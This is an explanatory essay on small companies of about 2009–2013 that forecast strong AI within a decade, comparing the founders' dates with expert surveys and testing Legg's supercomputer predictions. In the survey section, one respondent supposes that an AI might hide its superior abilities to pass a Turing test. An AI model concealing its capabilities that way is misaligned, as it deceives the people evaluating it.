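# Why some AI developers in the early 2010s argued that strong AI was feasible within a decade or so

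## The small companies that set out to build strong AI

Around 2010, people in the technology business mostly used "strong AI" to mean a machine with the general problem-solving ability of a human adult. No such machine existed, and few researchers were openly trying to make one. But between about 2009 and 2013, the founders of a handful of small companies said that strong AI was feasible within a decade or so. They argued that computers were getting faster, that anyone could now rent them by the hour over the internet, and that the amount of data was growing. They also argued that so few people were working on the problem that a modest increase in effort might speed progress considerably. Some of their forecasts applied only if something else happened first, such as a project receiving a stated sum of money.

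Much of the argument depends on how much computation hardware can perform, which engineers measure in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.2 by 0.75, and FLOP/s is the number of those operations a machine performs each second. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day (86,400 seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. A brain-equivalent estimate is the FLOP/s a computer would need to match the processing of a human brain. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a trained model, excluding any used to run it afterward.

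### What "strong AI" and "AGI" meant

The phrase "strong AI" began as the name of a philosophical claim. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the view that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, and so literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. He contrasted this with "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind.

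John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that this was false, using a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who reads only English sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules let him match the Chinese symbols by shape and work out which ones to hand back. The people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. Suppose he becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

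Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and scratch paper, does understand the stories. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, but would understand no more Chinese than before. Some defenders replied that the man now contains a second system that does understand Chinese. Searle thought they were assuming what they had to prove.

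Searle's Chinese room argument does not bear on whether engineers can build a machine that does what people do. He grants at the outset that the room's answers are perfect, and a customer or an investor would ask for nothing more. He also accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines and holds that another machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

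By the early 2000s the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for something much closer to an engineering target, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had already run one AI company, disliked the usage. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, gave two reasons. The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed a needless insult to the people who had built existing systems, and Searle had already given the phrase a specific meaning in philosophy. (Goertzel's own summary of Searle's claim, that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as though it has one, is looser than the original.)

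The replacement term came from a search for a book title. In about 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but could find nothing better. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007. Peter Voss, who founded another of the companies, gave a different account of the naming in a podcast interview with Morhardt, saying that he, Goertzel and Legg had settled on the title together. Goertzel's circle spread the term but was not the first to use it. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had written of "advanced artificial general intelligence"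 in a 1997 article on technology and security, as Goertzel learned some years later.

The founders used "AGI" to mean a system that can learn and perform the range of tasks humans can. The fullest statement of the idea from these years is *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach et al., 2011), a roadmap by twelve researchers, including Goertzel. Its practical goal comes from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, who argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted researchers to pursue that by building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special machine for each. The founders therefore treated strong AI and AGI as the same thing and could leave Searle's question about real understanding open.

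### A field built around narrow systems

Narrow AI is designed for one task or a few. The standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Craft (2012) reported in *Stronger* that it evaluated 200 million moves per second but could not use that skill outside chess.

IBM's question-answering system Watson was harder to classify as narrow AI because its knowledge was so broad. In early 2011 it beat two all-time champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! on clues that ranged across history, wordplay and pop culture. Adams and colleagues noted that Watson missed a clue about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier would have got right. More importantly, they argued, moving its technology to healthcare or a call center would take substantial reprogramming, along with people to score the relevant data by hand. They likened this to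 performing brain surgery on someone each time that person faced a new sort of task. Their own list of requirements for AGI starts with the condition that new tasks should need no reprogramming. By this test, the breadth of a system's knowledge matters less than whether people have to adapt the system to each new task.

Most AI researchers were content to work on narrow systems. In a thesis for MIT's science-writing program, Craft wrote that 95 percent of them were interested mainly in better robots or faster search engines. He gave no source, so the figure is best read as a journalist's impression, but the roadmap's twelve researchers also thought that most of the field had turned to specific subgoals. The money also went into narrow products, such as web search and Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's iPhone.

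A review of past AI forecasts by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) placed the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because many had learned from the failure of the earlier optimism. Even the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which were commercial programs with a narrow purpose.

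So a young researcher who talked about human-level AI risked looking naive. In 2006, Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein held a small, free AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he realised there that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and in some cases actual projects, which they kept quiet to protect their reputations. His sample was small, and he had recruited the speakers largely from his own social network. He also had a personal stake, since he said one of his main aims in building a community was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects.

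The community became more respectable after that. The first full AGI conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the series has run every year since, open on principle to any technical approach. Goertzel also co-wrote an article for *AI Magazine*, the field's mainstream periodical, with people from firms such as IBM. But the usual rewards of an academic career came more slowly. As late as October 2013, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* was not in the citation index that universities use to decide which publications count.

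The field also had no agreed way to measure progress. When the roadmap group met in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009, it had neither a defined starting point nor a common target, and Adams and colleagues remarked that there were nearly as many AGI architectures as researchers. They chose child development, from infancy to adulthood, as their yardstick, with seven test scenarios as milestones. They called the lack of a common framework for comparing results the greatest impediment to progress.

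### The five ventures

Several of the founders knew each other or had worked together. Legg, who would co-found DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel, and Voss knew them both from the time of the book. Itamar Arel of Binatix presented the roadmap idea at the 2009 AGI conference and then wrote the paper with Goertzel and others. Founders who said similar things about the prospects for strong AI had often been to the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

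Goertzel took the longest route. His first AI company, Webmind, started with six co-founders and seed money for only a few months, according to *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel 2001), which he wrote a week after the company closed in April 2001. He then founded Novamente LLC, a small software firm funded largely by contract work, and in 2008 he and his colleagues released part of its code as OpenCog, an open-source project that volunteers and students could join. Novamente and OpenCog both worked in the tradition of cognitive architecture, which joins separate modules for memory, reasoning, perception and action into one system. By 2012 Goertzel had a laboratory in Hong Kong, where, Craft reported, his software agents learned in a virtual world made of blocks. No single backer funded the work. In October 2013 he was chief scientist of a financial prediction firm, chairman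 of the OpenCog Foundation, Novamente and a bioinformatics company, and a research professor at Xiamen University in China.

Before working on AI, Peter Voss built an electronics and software company in South Africa that grew from a garage to 400 people and listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. After leaving it, he studied intelligence for five years by his account to Morhardt, or ten according to Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, and then started Adaptive AI Inc. in the early 2000s. The company took about five years to get off the ground. It eventually sold software that answers telephone calls for businesses, and Voss hoped the income would pay for research into general intelligence.

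Voss himself described a weakness in the plan. He told Emerj that writing human knowledge into a system by hand is always the quicker and cheaper way to get good results for a customer, so a firm with customers keeps moving away from general AI. "There are tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow," he said. He therefore separated research from the telephone business by putting it in another company, AGI Innovations, which the call software would fund. This protected the researchers from customers' demands, but their budget still depended on how well a narrow product sold.

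Itamar Arel founded Binatix while he was a professor at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, where the roadmap group held its 2009 workshop. Little is publicly documented about the company's staff, backers or products in these years, but more is known about Arel's specialty, deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network is a web of simple computing units whose connections a program adjusts as it processes examples. In a deep network, each layer builds on the features detected by the layer below. For images, these are edges, then shapes, then whole objects. The network learns these features from the data without a programmer specifying them.

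Dileep George and Scott Phoenix started Vicarious in California in 2010. Phoenix, an entrepreneur, appears in early press reports under his former name, Scott Brown. George, the scientist of the pair, had co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins, who held that the brain works by storing memories and using them to predict what comes next. Vicarious began with computer vision. It had no phone service or consulting arm to support it, so it relied on investors who were willing to wait. In 2012 it raised $15 million from a group that included Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, and Good Ventures, the philanthropic organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

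Founders Fund also backed DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg had written his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general intelligence and a regular at the AGI conferences. Suleyman had worked in social enterprise and policy. In 2009, Legg had argued on his blog that a funder who cared about safe AGI should act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping any that failed to make progress. DeepMind kept a low profile and had grown to several dozen people by the end of 2013, which was large for this group of companies. Its website at the time listed simulations, e-commerce and games as first commercial uses. Its researchers put much of their effort into reinforcement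 learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward such as points in a game, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more reward.

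## What the founders forecast, and how their dates compared with other experts'

In October 2009, Itamar Arel of Binatix said that a "baby" AGI was three to five years away and that human-level AGI could follow within ten, at a cost of about $10 million. Two months later Shane Legg, who was about to co-found DeepMind, wrote that the most likely year for human-level AGI was 2025. These are different sorts of claim, though both could be summarized as "AGI in a decade or so". Arel gave a time within which human-level AGI could arrive and Legg gave the most likely year, so different evidence would be needed to show that either man was wrong.

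### Dates, probabilities, conditions and plans

A forecast that names a date is the easiest kind to check. If a forecaster says that human-level AI will exist by 2020, and it doesn't, he was wrong. A probability distribution, with perhaps a 10 percent chance of human-level AI before 2018 and a 50 percent chance before 2028, is harder to prove wrong because it allows some chance for almost any outcome. The outcome counts against the forecaster only if human-level AI arrives at a time he thought very unlikely, or fails to arrive by a time when he was nearly sure it would.

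Other forecasts were conditional, such as the ones that depended on funding. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) treats a plan as a type of conditional forecast, which says that something will work if somebody decides to do it. Its example is the claim that a detailed scan of someone's brain, run as a computer simulation, would give us an AI. A person could believe this without knowing whether anyone will ever pay for the scan.

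The founders' forecasts were often plans with dates attached. Investors want to know what their money will buy and when, so founders describe a project, a budget and a schedule. When other people repeat the claim, they remember only the schedule.

### What each founder said

| Who and when | Forecast | Condition | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arel, October 2009 | "Baby" AGI in 3 to 5 years, human level within 10 | Funding | About $10 million |
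| Goertzel, 2009 | 80% chance of human level within 10 years | Generous funding | About $3 million a year would be enough |
| Goertzel, 2009 | 70% chance of human level within 20 years | Funding stays as it was | – |
| Legg, end of 2009 | Human level most likely in 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 | – | – |
| Voss, about 2010 | Human level within a decade | Sufficient funding | – |
| Vicarious, 2011 | Human-level object recognition in 5 years, with investors looking 15 or more years ahead | – | – |
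| Legg, end of 2011 | Same mode and mean, plus a "proto-AGI" within 8 years | No disaster such as a nuclear war | – |
| Goertzel, 2013 | Human level by 2025 | Funding | – |

Arel, Goertzel and Voss all forecast AGI within ten years, provided there was enough funding. Legg thought the most likely year was fifteen years away. Vicarious had a much smaller goal than AGI, a program that could recognise objects as well as a person can, and its investors did not expect AGI for fifteen years or more.

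The sums were small by the standards of the technology business. Arel's $10 million was less than Vicarious raised in 2012 alone, and Goertzel's $3 million a year would have come to $30 million over the whole decade. Goertzel also thought that AGI would probably arrive without the extra money, only later. (The interviewer's summary of the 2009 conversation gives his twenty-year figure as 80 percent instead of 70. On that version, generous funding would simply have brought the same odds forward by ten years.)

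Two of the forecasts were for systems short of human level. Arel's "baby" AGI was presumably a system that learns in a general way but only at the level of a small child, since the roadmap he was working on with Goertzel measured progress against child development. Legg expected to see a proto-AGI by about the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, nearly all of them learned rather than programmed in, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including some that were new to it.

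### Ten years as a goal

Goertzel had been giving a ten-year forecast since at least 2006, when he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The Singularity is the supposed point at which machines smarter than people take over the work of inventing new technology. According to The New Atlantis (2009), a journal on technology and society, he told that year's Singularity Summit that he had seven years left, but that the ten-year figure had always depended on people really trying. He ended by asking for money and C++ programmers.

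By that count the deadline was 2016. In his interview the same year, 2009, the ten years ran to 2019, and by 2013 he was saying 2025. The 2006 talk was about a Singularity and the later statements were about human-level AGI, but a Singularity is if anything harder to reach. Moving the date nine years later within four years would be embarrassing for an ordinary prediction.

Goertzel replied that ten years was a goal. He thought that how soon people solve a problem depends partly on how soon they believe they can, and he gave the example of the mathematician George Dantzig. As a student at Berkeley in 1939, Dantzig arrived late for a statistics class and copied down two problems from the blackboard, assuming they were homework. He handed in solutions some days later, unaware that the problems were famous and unsolved. If he had known, he might never have tried them. Goertzel also drew a comparison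 with the Manhattan Project, in which the American government built an atomic bomb in about three years once it had decided to spend whatever it took.

These examples support the idea that confidence and effort matter, but they are poor evidence for a ten-year timeline. We hear about Dantzig because he succeeded, but not about the students who tried open problems and failed. The bomb builders started with a good deal of established physics. They knew that splitting a uranium nucleus releases energy and had strong reasons to expect that a chain reaction was possible.

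Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress that comes from hard work and money, and people can estimate it fairly well. Video game publishers often announce release dates that turn out to be too optimistic but are rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Progress that depends on insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from the nineteenth century, because they can't know when the necessary idea will come. AGI is even harder to predict, since nobody can even state which ideas are missing. Armstrong and Sotala therefore think we should trust a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster can make a good case that grind is all that remains. Goertzel believed he already had a workable design, and his schedule makes sense only if he was right.

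### What the condition does to the odds

Suppose Goertzel was exactly right that generous funding would give an 80 percent chance of success within ten years. Someone in 2009 who wanted to know the chance of human-level AGI by 2019 would still have needed two more numbers: the chance that the money would arrive (q) and the chance of success within the same ten years if it did not (r). The overall chance is then

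0.8q + r(1 − q)

Suppose the money has a 10 percent chance of arriving, and the project has an 80 percent chance of success with it and a 20 percent chance without it. The funded case then contributes 8 percent and the unfunded case 18 percent, for a total of 26 percent. So a person could accept everything Goertzel said about funded research and still think that AGI by 2019 was unlikely. If the chance of success without funding stays at 20 percent, the total reaches 50 percent only when the money has a 50 percent chance of arriving.

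The 20 percent is just an illustration, and Goertzel would probably have chosen a higher figure, since he gave a 70 percent chance of success over twenty years at existing funding. If the chance were the same in every year, that would mean about 45 percent over the first ten, and the total would rise to 49 percent. But the early years of a research project usually go into building things that the later years depend on, so success should be more likely in the second decade than in the first. The right value of r on Goertzel's own view is therefore probably below 45 percent.

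Making a forecast conditional on funding also protects the forecaster, because nobody can show that he was wrong if the money never comes. Voss's condition is the most protective because he asked for "sufficient" funding, so if a funded project fails, he can always say that the funding was insufficient. Arel and Goertzel named amounts, so a sceptic with $10 million could have tested their forecasts.

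### Legg's distribution

Legg attached no such condition. He posted his yearly review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), on his blog in the last days of 2009. In it he said that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and that he had now tried to be more precise. The year he thought most likely, the mode, was still about 2025. His mean was later, 2028, because of the probability he gave to the 2030s. He gave a 90 percent probability to the and years between 2018 and 2036. Two years later he kept the same mode and mean and described the distribution as log-normal.

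A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve. The logarithm of the waiting time follows an ordinary bell curve with centre μ and width σ, so the waiting time itself can never be negative and has a long tail of late dates. Counting the waiting time in years from the end of 2009,

mode = exp(μ − σ²), median = exp(μ), mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Legg's mode is 15 years and his mean is 18. Dividing the mean by the mode gives exp(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ² is about 0.12 and σ about 0.35. The median is then 15 × exp(0.12), or about 17 years, which is around 2027. Dividing and multiplying the median by exp(1.645 × 0.35), or about 1.77, gives a middle 90 percent of 9.5 to 30 years, or roughly 2019 to 2040.

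That range ends four years later than the one Legg stated, most likely because he cut off the tails differently. The shortest interval that holds 90 percent of this curve runs from about 2018 to 2037, which is very close to his range. It leaves out more of the late tail than the early one because the late tail is longer, so trimming it shortens the interval more. If he did use that interval, most of the 10 percent he left out lay after 2036, and he gave AGI a greater chance of arriving after that date than the 5 percent a reader might assume.

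The same curve gives human-level AGI a 6 or 7 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2019, whereas Goertzel would have said 80 percent if the work were funded. This gap is the clearest measure of how far Legg was from those who forecast AGI within ten years, although he and they all expected to see it within their working lives.

In 2011, Legg gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which he saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe. The 2028 date agrees well with his earlier numbers, but the 2050 date doesn't, since the reconstructed curve reaches 90 percent in about 2036. Either he had become much less sure that AGI would arrive by the late 2030s, or he had never settled on a view of how late it might arrive.

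### What other experts expected

Three surveys from these years show what other people close to the subject thought. The earliest, which Ben Goertzel helped to run, polled 21 people at AGI-09, the AGI conference held in Washington in March 2009 (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011, *How long until human-level AI?*). Seventeen of them were actively doing AI research, and six were doctoral students. The organisers asked when AI would reach various milestones, including the Turing test, in which a machine must pass as human in conversation. The median answers for that test were 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts.

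The respondents disagreed about the order in which AI would reach the milestones. One thought that an AI might do Nobel-quality science before it could pass a Turing test, because in the test it would have to hide its superior abilities. Another thought that an AI could pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. The median dates for a 50 percent chance of success were 2030 for the exam and 2045 for the science, so this small group's forecast for "human-level" AI varies by fifteen years depending only on how the term is defined.

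The respondents were also asked about funding, and their answers are awkward for the founders. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine account of the same survey, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) report that most respondents doubted a massive increase in funding would help much. Several thought it would slow progress, because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. According to AI Impacts, respondents shifted their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error). The organisers thought these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents were the people who would have received the money.

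This doesn't quite contradict Arel or Goertzel, who were asking for about $10 million rather than $100 billion. Several respondents recommended modest grants to a variety of groups, which is close to what the founders wanted. But many also thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. If they were right, no amount of funding could guarantee success by a particular year.

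In January 2011, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on machine intelligence and polled the participants. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, from about 41 percent of those present. The survey used a demanding definition of machine intelligence, a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine were 2028, 2050 and 2150. No one gave a 50 percent date earlier than 2030, so even Legg's central estimate would have been the earliest in the survey.

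The participants also judged which type of organisation was most likely to develop AGI first. They gave the highest probabilities to industry, universities and the military, and generally lower ones to small independent groups and open-source projects, which made up most of the ventures promising AGI at the time.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom carried out the largest of the three surveys, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited about 550 people, and 170 replied. To avoid terms associated with a particular camp, they coined "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

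They sent the question to four groups: people who had attended that December's AGI conferences in Oxford, the hundred most cited living authors in AI, members of the Greek association of AI researchers, and participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, who were often critical of claims about easy progress.

| Who answered | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
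| AGI-09 participants, 2009 (Turing test) | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford machine intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, asked in 2012 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek AI association, 2013 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited AI authors, 2013 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups together | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

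People usually quote the combined figure of 2040, but 72 of the 170 replies came from AGI conference attendees, and each of the other groups gave a median close to 2050. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who answered "never", which was 4 percent of respondents for the 50 percent date and 16.5 percent for the 90 percent date. Including them would make the medians later, though only slightly for the 50 percent date.

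All four groups in that survey put the 10 percent date between 2020 and 2024, about a decade ahead. Experts thus saw AGI within ten years as a long shot, while the founders in the ten-year camp thought it likely if someone paid for it. In principle, both could be right. Someone who believed Goertzel's 80 percent, but gave the funding a 5 percent chance of arriving and the unfunded field a 6 percent chance of success, would also have answered "about 10 percent". But this reading is doubtful, because most AGI-09 respondents who were asked about funding didn't think lack of money was the obstacle.

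Researchers with no particular interest in AGI were even more sceptical. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. According to unpublished results that Müller and Bostrom obtained, six of 123 people said within ten years, 50 said in more than fifty years, and 50 said never.

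Expert opinion also shifts, however. In later polls tabulated by AI Impacts, the median 50 percent date among researchers who had published at leading conferences was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. An estimate that moves thirteen years in one year cannot have been very well founded. The early surveys therefore show how unusual the founders' views were, but not how wrong they were.

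### Why the founders' dates were early

One possible explanation is that nobody can forecast AGI well, and that founders followed the same habits as everyone else. Armstrong and Sotala tested this with a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. The most common forecast was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, and predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. People were not especially likely to predict that AI would arrive just before their own deaths, contrary to a popular theory.

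They had a reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts do well at tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts AGI gets no such feedback for decades. A date about twenty years away is also comfortable, because it makes the forecaster's work sound important with little risk of being proved wrong during their current career.

Legg's forecast fits this pattern better than the bolder ones do. Its mode was 15 years away and its mean 18, where predictions tend to cluster. A ten-year forecast is riskier for the person who makes it, because his colleagues will still be around to point out if he was wrong, although the condition about funding reduces that risk.

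The paper's best-known result, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. It did have a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", meaning someone's expert judgment without further reasons. The number of predictions marked that way, 62, matched the number of experts in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently assumed that this column showed whether the person making the prediction was an expert. As a result, five people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups, and Goertzel was among the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was an error.

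Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. AI was 10 to 25 years away in 54 percent of AGI researchers' predictions, 47 percent of futurists', and 27 percent of other AI researchers'. It was more than 75 years away in 8 percent of AGI researchers' predictions and 23 percent of other AI researchers'. The data are sparse, and Grace didn't have time to repeat the whole analysis. But they suggest that AGI researchers' dates were closer to futurists' dates than to other AI researchers'.

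The obvious reason the founders' dates were earlier is self-selection. People who think that AGI is a century away have little reason to spend their careers on it, and even less to start a company. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a later review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, suggests reducing this effect by asking AI researchers in general. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the gap between AGI conference-goers and the most cited AI authors was ten years at the 50 percent mark and only two years at the 10 percent mark. So choosing to work on AGI may account for about a decade of optimism. It can't account for all of the founders' optimism, since they were outliers even among AGI conference-goers, who typically said 2040.

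Selection can also affect who answers a survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey and called it a waste of time. They wondered how many others had stayed away for similar reasons, so they picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them by personal email, but only three answered. That is too few to conclude much from, though the two in the group of most cited authors expected AGI earlier than the rest of their group, not later as one would expect if sceptics had stayed away.

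In the comments under Legg's 2009 post, Carl Shulman, who was working on the long-term effects of AI, asked whether people with comparable ability and knowledge would make similarly clustered predictions. Shulman thought they would not, and said Legg therefore needed a good explanation of why they disagreed with him before he could be 90 percent sure of an eighteen-year window. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use in designing AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, but he admitted that there was "quite likely a selection bias", both in whom he asked and in who bothered to study all these subjects.

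Shulman then cited Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert on both AI and the mind, as a counterexample. Tenenbaum disagreed very strongly with the estimates, especially the 90 percent estimate. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right", but thought that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much with AGI. When pressed, Legg said he hadn't had a lot of exposure to cognitive science and that the papers people had sent him seemed shaky and speculative.

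Shulman had the stronger argument. Legg may have been right about which fields mattered, but he had defined the relevant experts as people who shared his interests, and those are the people most likely to share his conclusions. Others in his field also disagreed with him about cognitive science. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most, 48 percent of respondents chose cognitive science and 40 percent chose neural networks. These objections mean that the range around a central guess of 2025 or 2028 should have been wider, as Legg's own answer of 2050 in 2011 suggests, but they don't make the guess itself a bad one.

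The other common explanation for early dates is that founders needed to raise money, though this doesn't fit the companies that did raise it very well. Venture funds typically run for about ten years, so an AGI that arrives in twenty is of little use to their backers, and a founder has an obvious reason to say ten. The forecasts of Arel, Goertzel and Voss were practically requests for funding. But founders could evidently raise money without promising AGI within ten years. Founders Fund backed Vicarious, whose investors were prepared to wait fifteen years or more, and DeepMind, one of whose founders had publicly put the most likely date fifteen years away.

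Fundraising cannot explain Legg's date either, since by his own account he had been predicting 2025 since about 2000, a decade before he had a company to finance. For those who predicted AGI within ten years, it is hard to separate the need for money from real conviction. Someone who believes that AGI is ten years and a few million dollars away will naturally try to raise the money, and will tell investors the same things whether or not they want to hear them.

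## The argument from growing computing power

Whatever part fundraising played in their dates, the founders also had arguments. The one they shared most widely was about hardware, and it has three premises:

1. The speed of the best computers grows exponentially.
2. A brain does a finite amount of processing each second, so a computer of some finite speed could match it.
3. Computers have already reached that speed, or soon will.

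The conclusion is that hardware is no longer an obstacle to AGI. But someone could accept all three premises and still think that AGI was a century away, because nobody knew what program to run. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, similarly warned that even if his estimates are right, it doesn't follow that AI as capable as a brain will arrive soon.

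Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew the stronger conclusion that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*). If so, trends in computer speed can be used to forecast AI. As evidence from his own field, he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the computers used in AI and robotics were still stuck at about a million instructions per second in the mid-1980s, although they had become much cheaper. From about 1990 they got faster, and by the middle of the decade an expensive workstation was 100 times as fast. Robots then began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at speed. The timing fits his view, though programmers presumably also learned a good deal in those years.

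Shane Legg made a weaker version of the argument. At the end of 2009 he wrote that computing power was unlikely to be the issue any more, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He still expected faster computers to help, since researchers could use them to search for algorithms and the algorithms could be less efficient.

### Legg's hardware predictions

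Legg had plotted the fastest computers of the previous fifty years by their scores on LINPACK, a test of how fast a machine solves a very large set of linear equations. People had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that the growth in computing power couldn't last another decade, and both times they were wrong. He predicted that the trend would roughly continue, with the fastest computers reaching about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. He thought they were heading for 10^20 FLOP/s before 2030, even if growth slowed a little after 2020.

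The 2020 figure was not a bold prediction, since IBM was already discussing how to build such a machine and Legg had the impression that people in supercomputing generally thought it achievable. The prediction can be checked easily against the TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's fastest computers by LINPACK score since 1993.

| Date of list | Fastest machine | FLOP/s on LINPACK |
|---|---|---|
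| November 2009 | Jaguar, United States | 1.8 × 10^15 |
| June 2020 | Fugaku, Japan | 4.2 × 10^17 |
| May 2022 | Frontier, United States | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| November 2026 | LineShine, China | 2.2 × 10^18 |

According to TOP500 (2020), Fugaku scored 415.5 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s) in June 2020, about 42 percent of what Legg had predicted. Its nearest competitor, the American machine Summit, scored 148.6 petaflops, according to RIKEN (2020), the Japanese institute behind Fugaku. Frontier became the first listed machine to pass 10^18 FLOP/s seventeen months after the end of 2020, with a score of 1.102 × 10^18 (TOP500, *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling*, 2022). insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) reported that, by many accounts, China already had two such machines running, one of them for more than a year, but neither was submitted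 to the list.

Legg was slightly too optimistic. To rise from Jaguar's speed to 10^18 by the end of 2020, the record had to double about every 14 months, but it doubled about every 17. That is a small error for a forecast made eleven years ahead about a quantity that grew 250-fold.

Legg's prediction was a near miss when judged by LINPACK scores, which his graph showed. It was arguably right on time if less precise arithmetic counts. LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than neural networks need, and Fugaku's peak speed with shorter numbers was above 10^18 operations per second in 2020.

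His figure for 2030 is much less likely to prove right. Five machines had passed 10^18 by June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), but the fastest had reached only 2.198 × 10^18, about twice Frontier's first score four years earlier. To reach 10^20 by the end of 2029, the record would have to double about every seven months. Even the combined speed of all 500 machines on the November 2026 list was only 1.957 × 10^19, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

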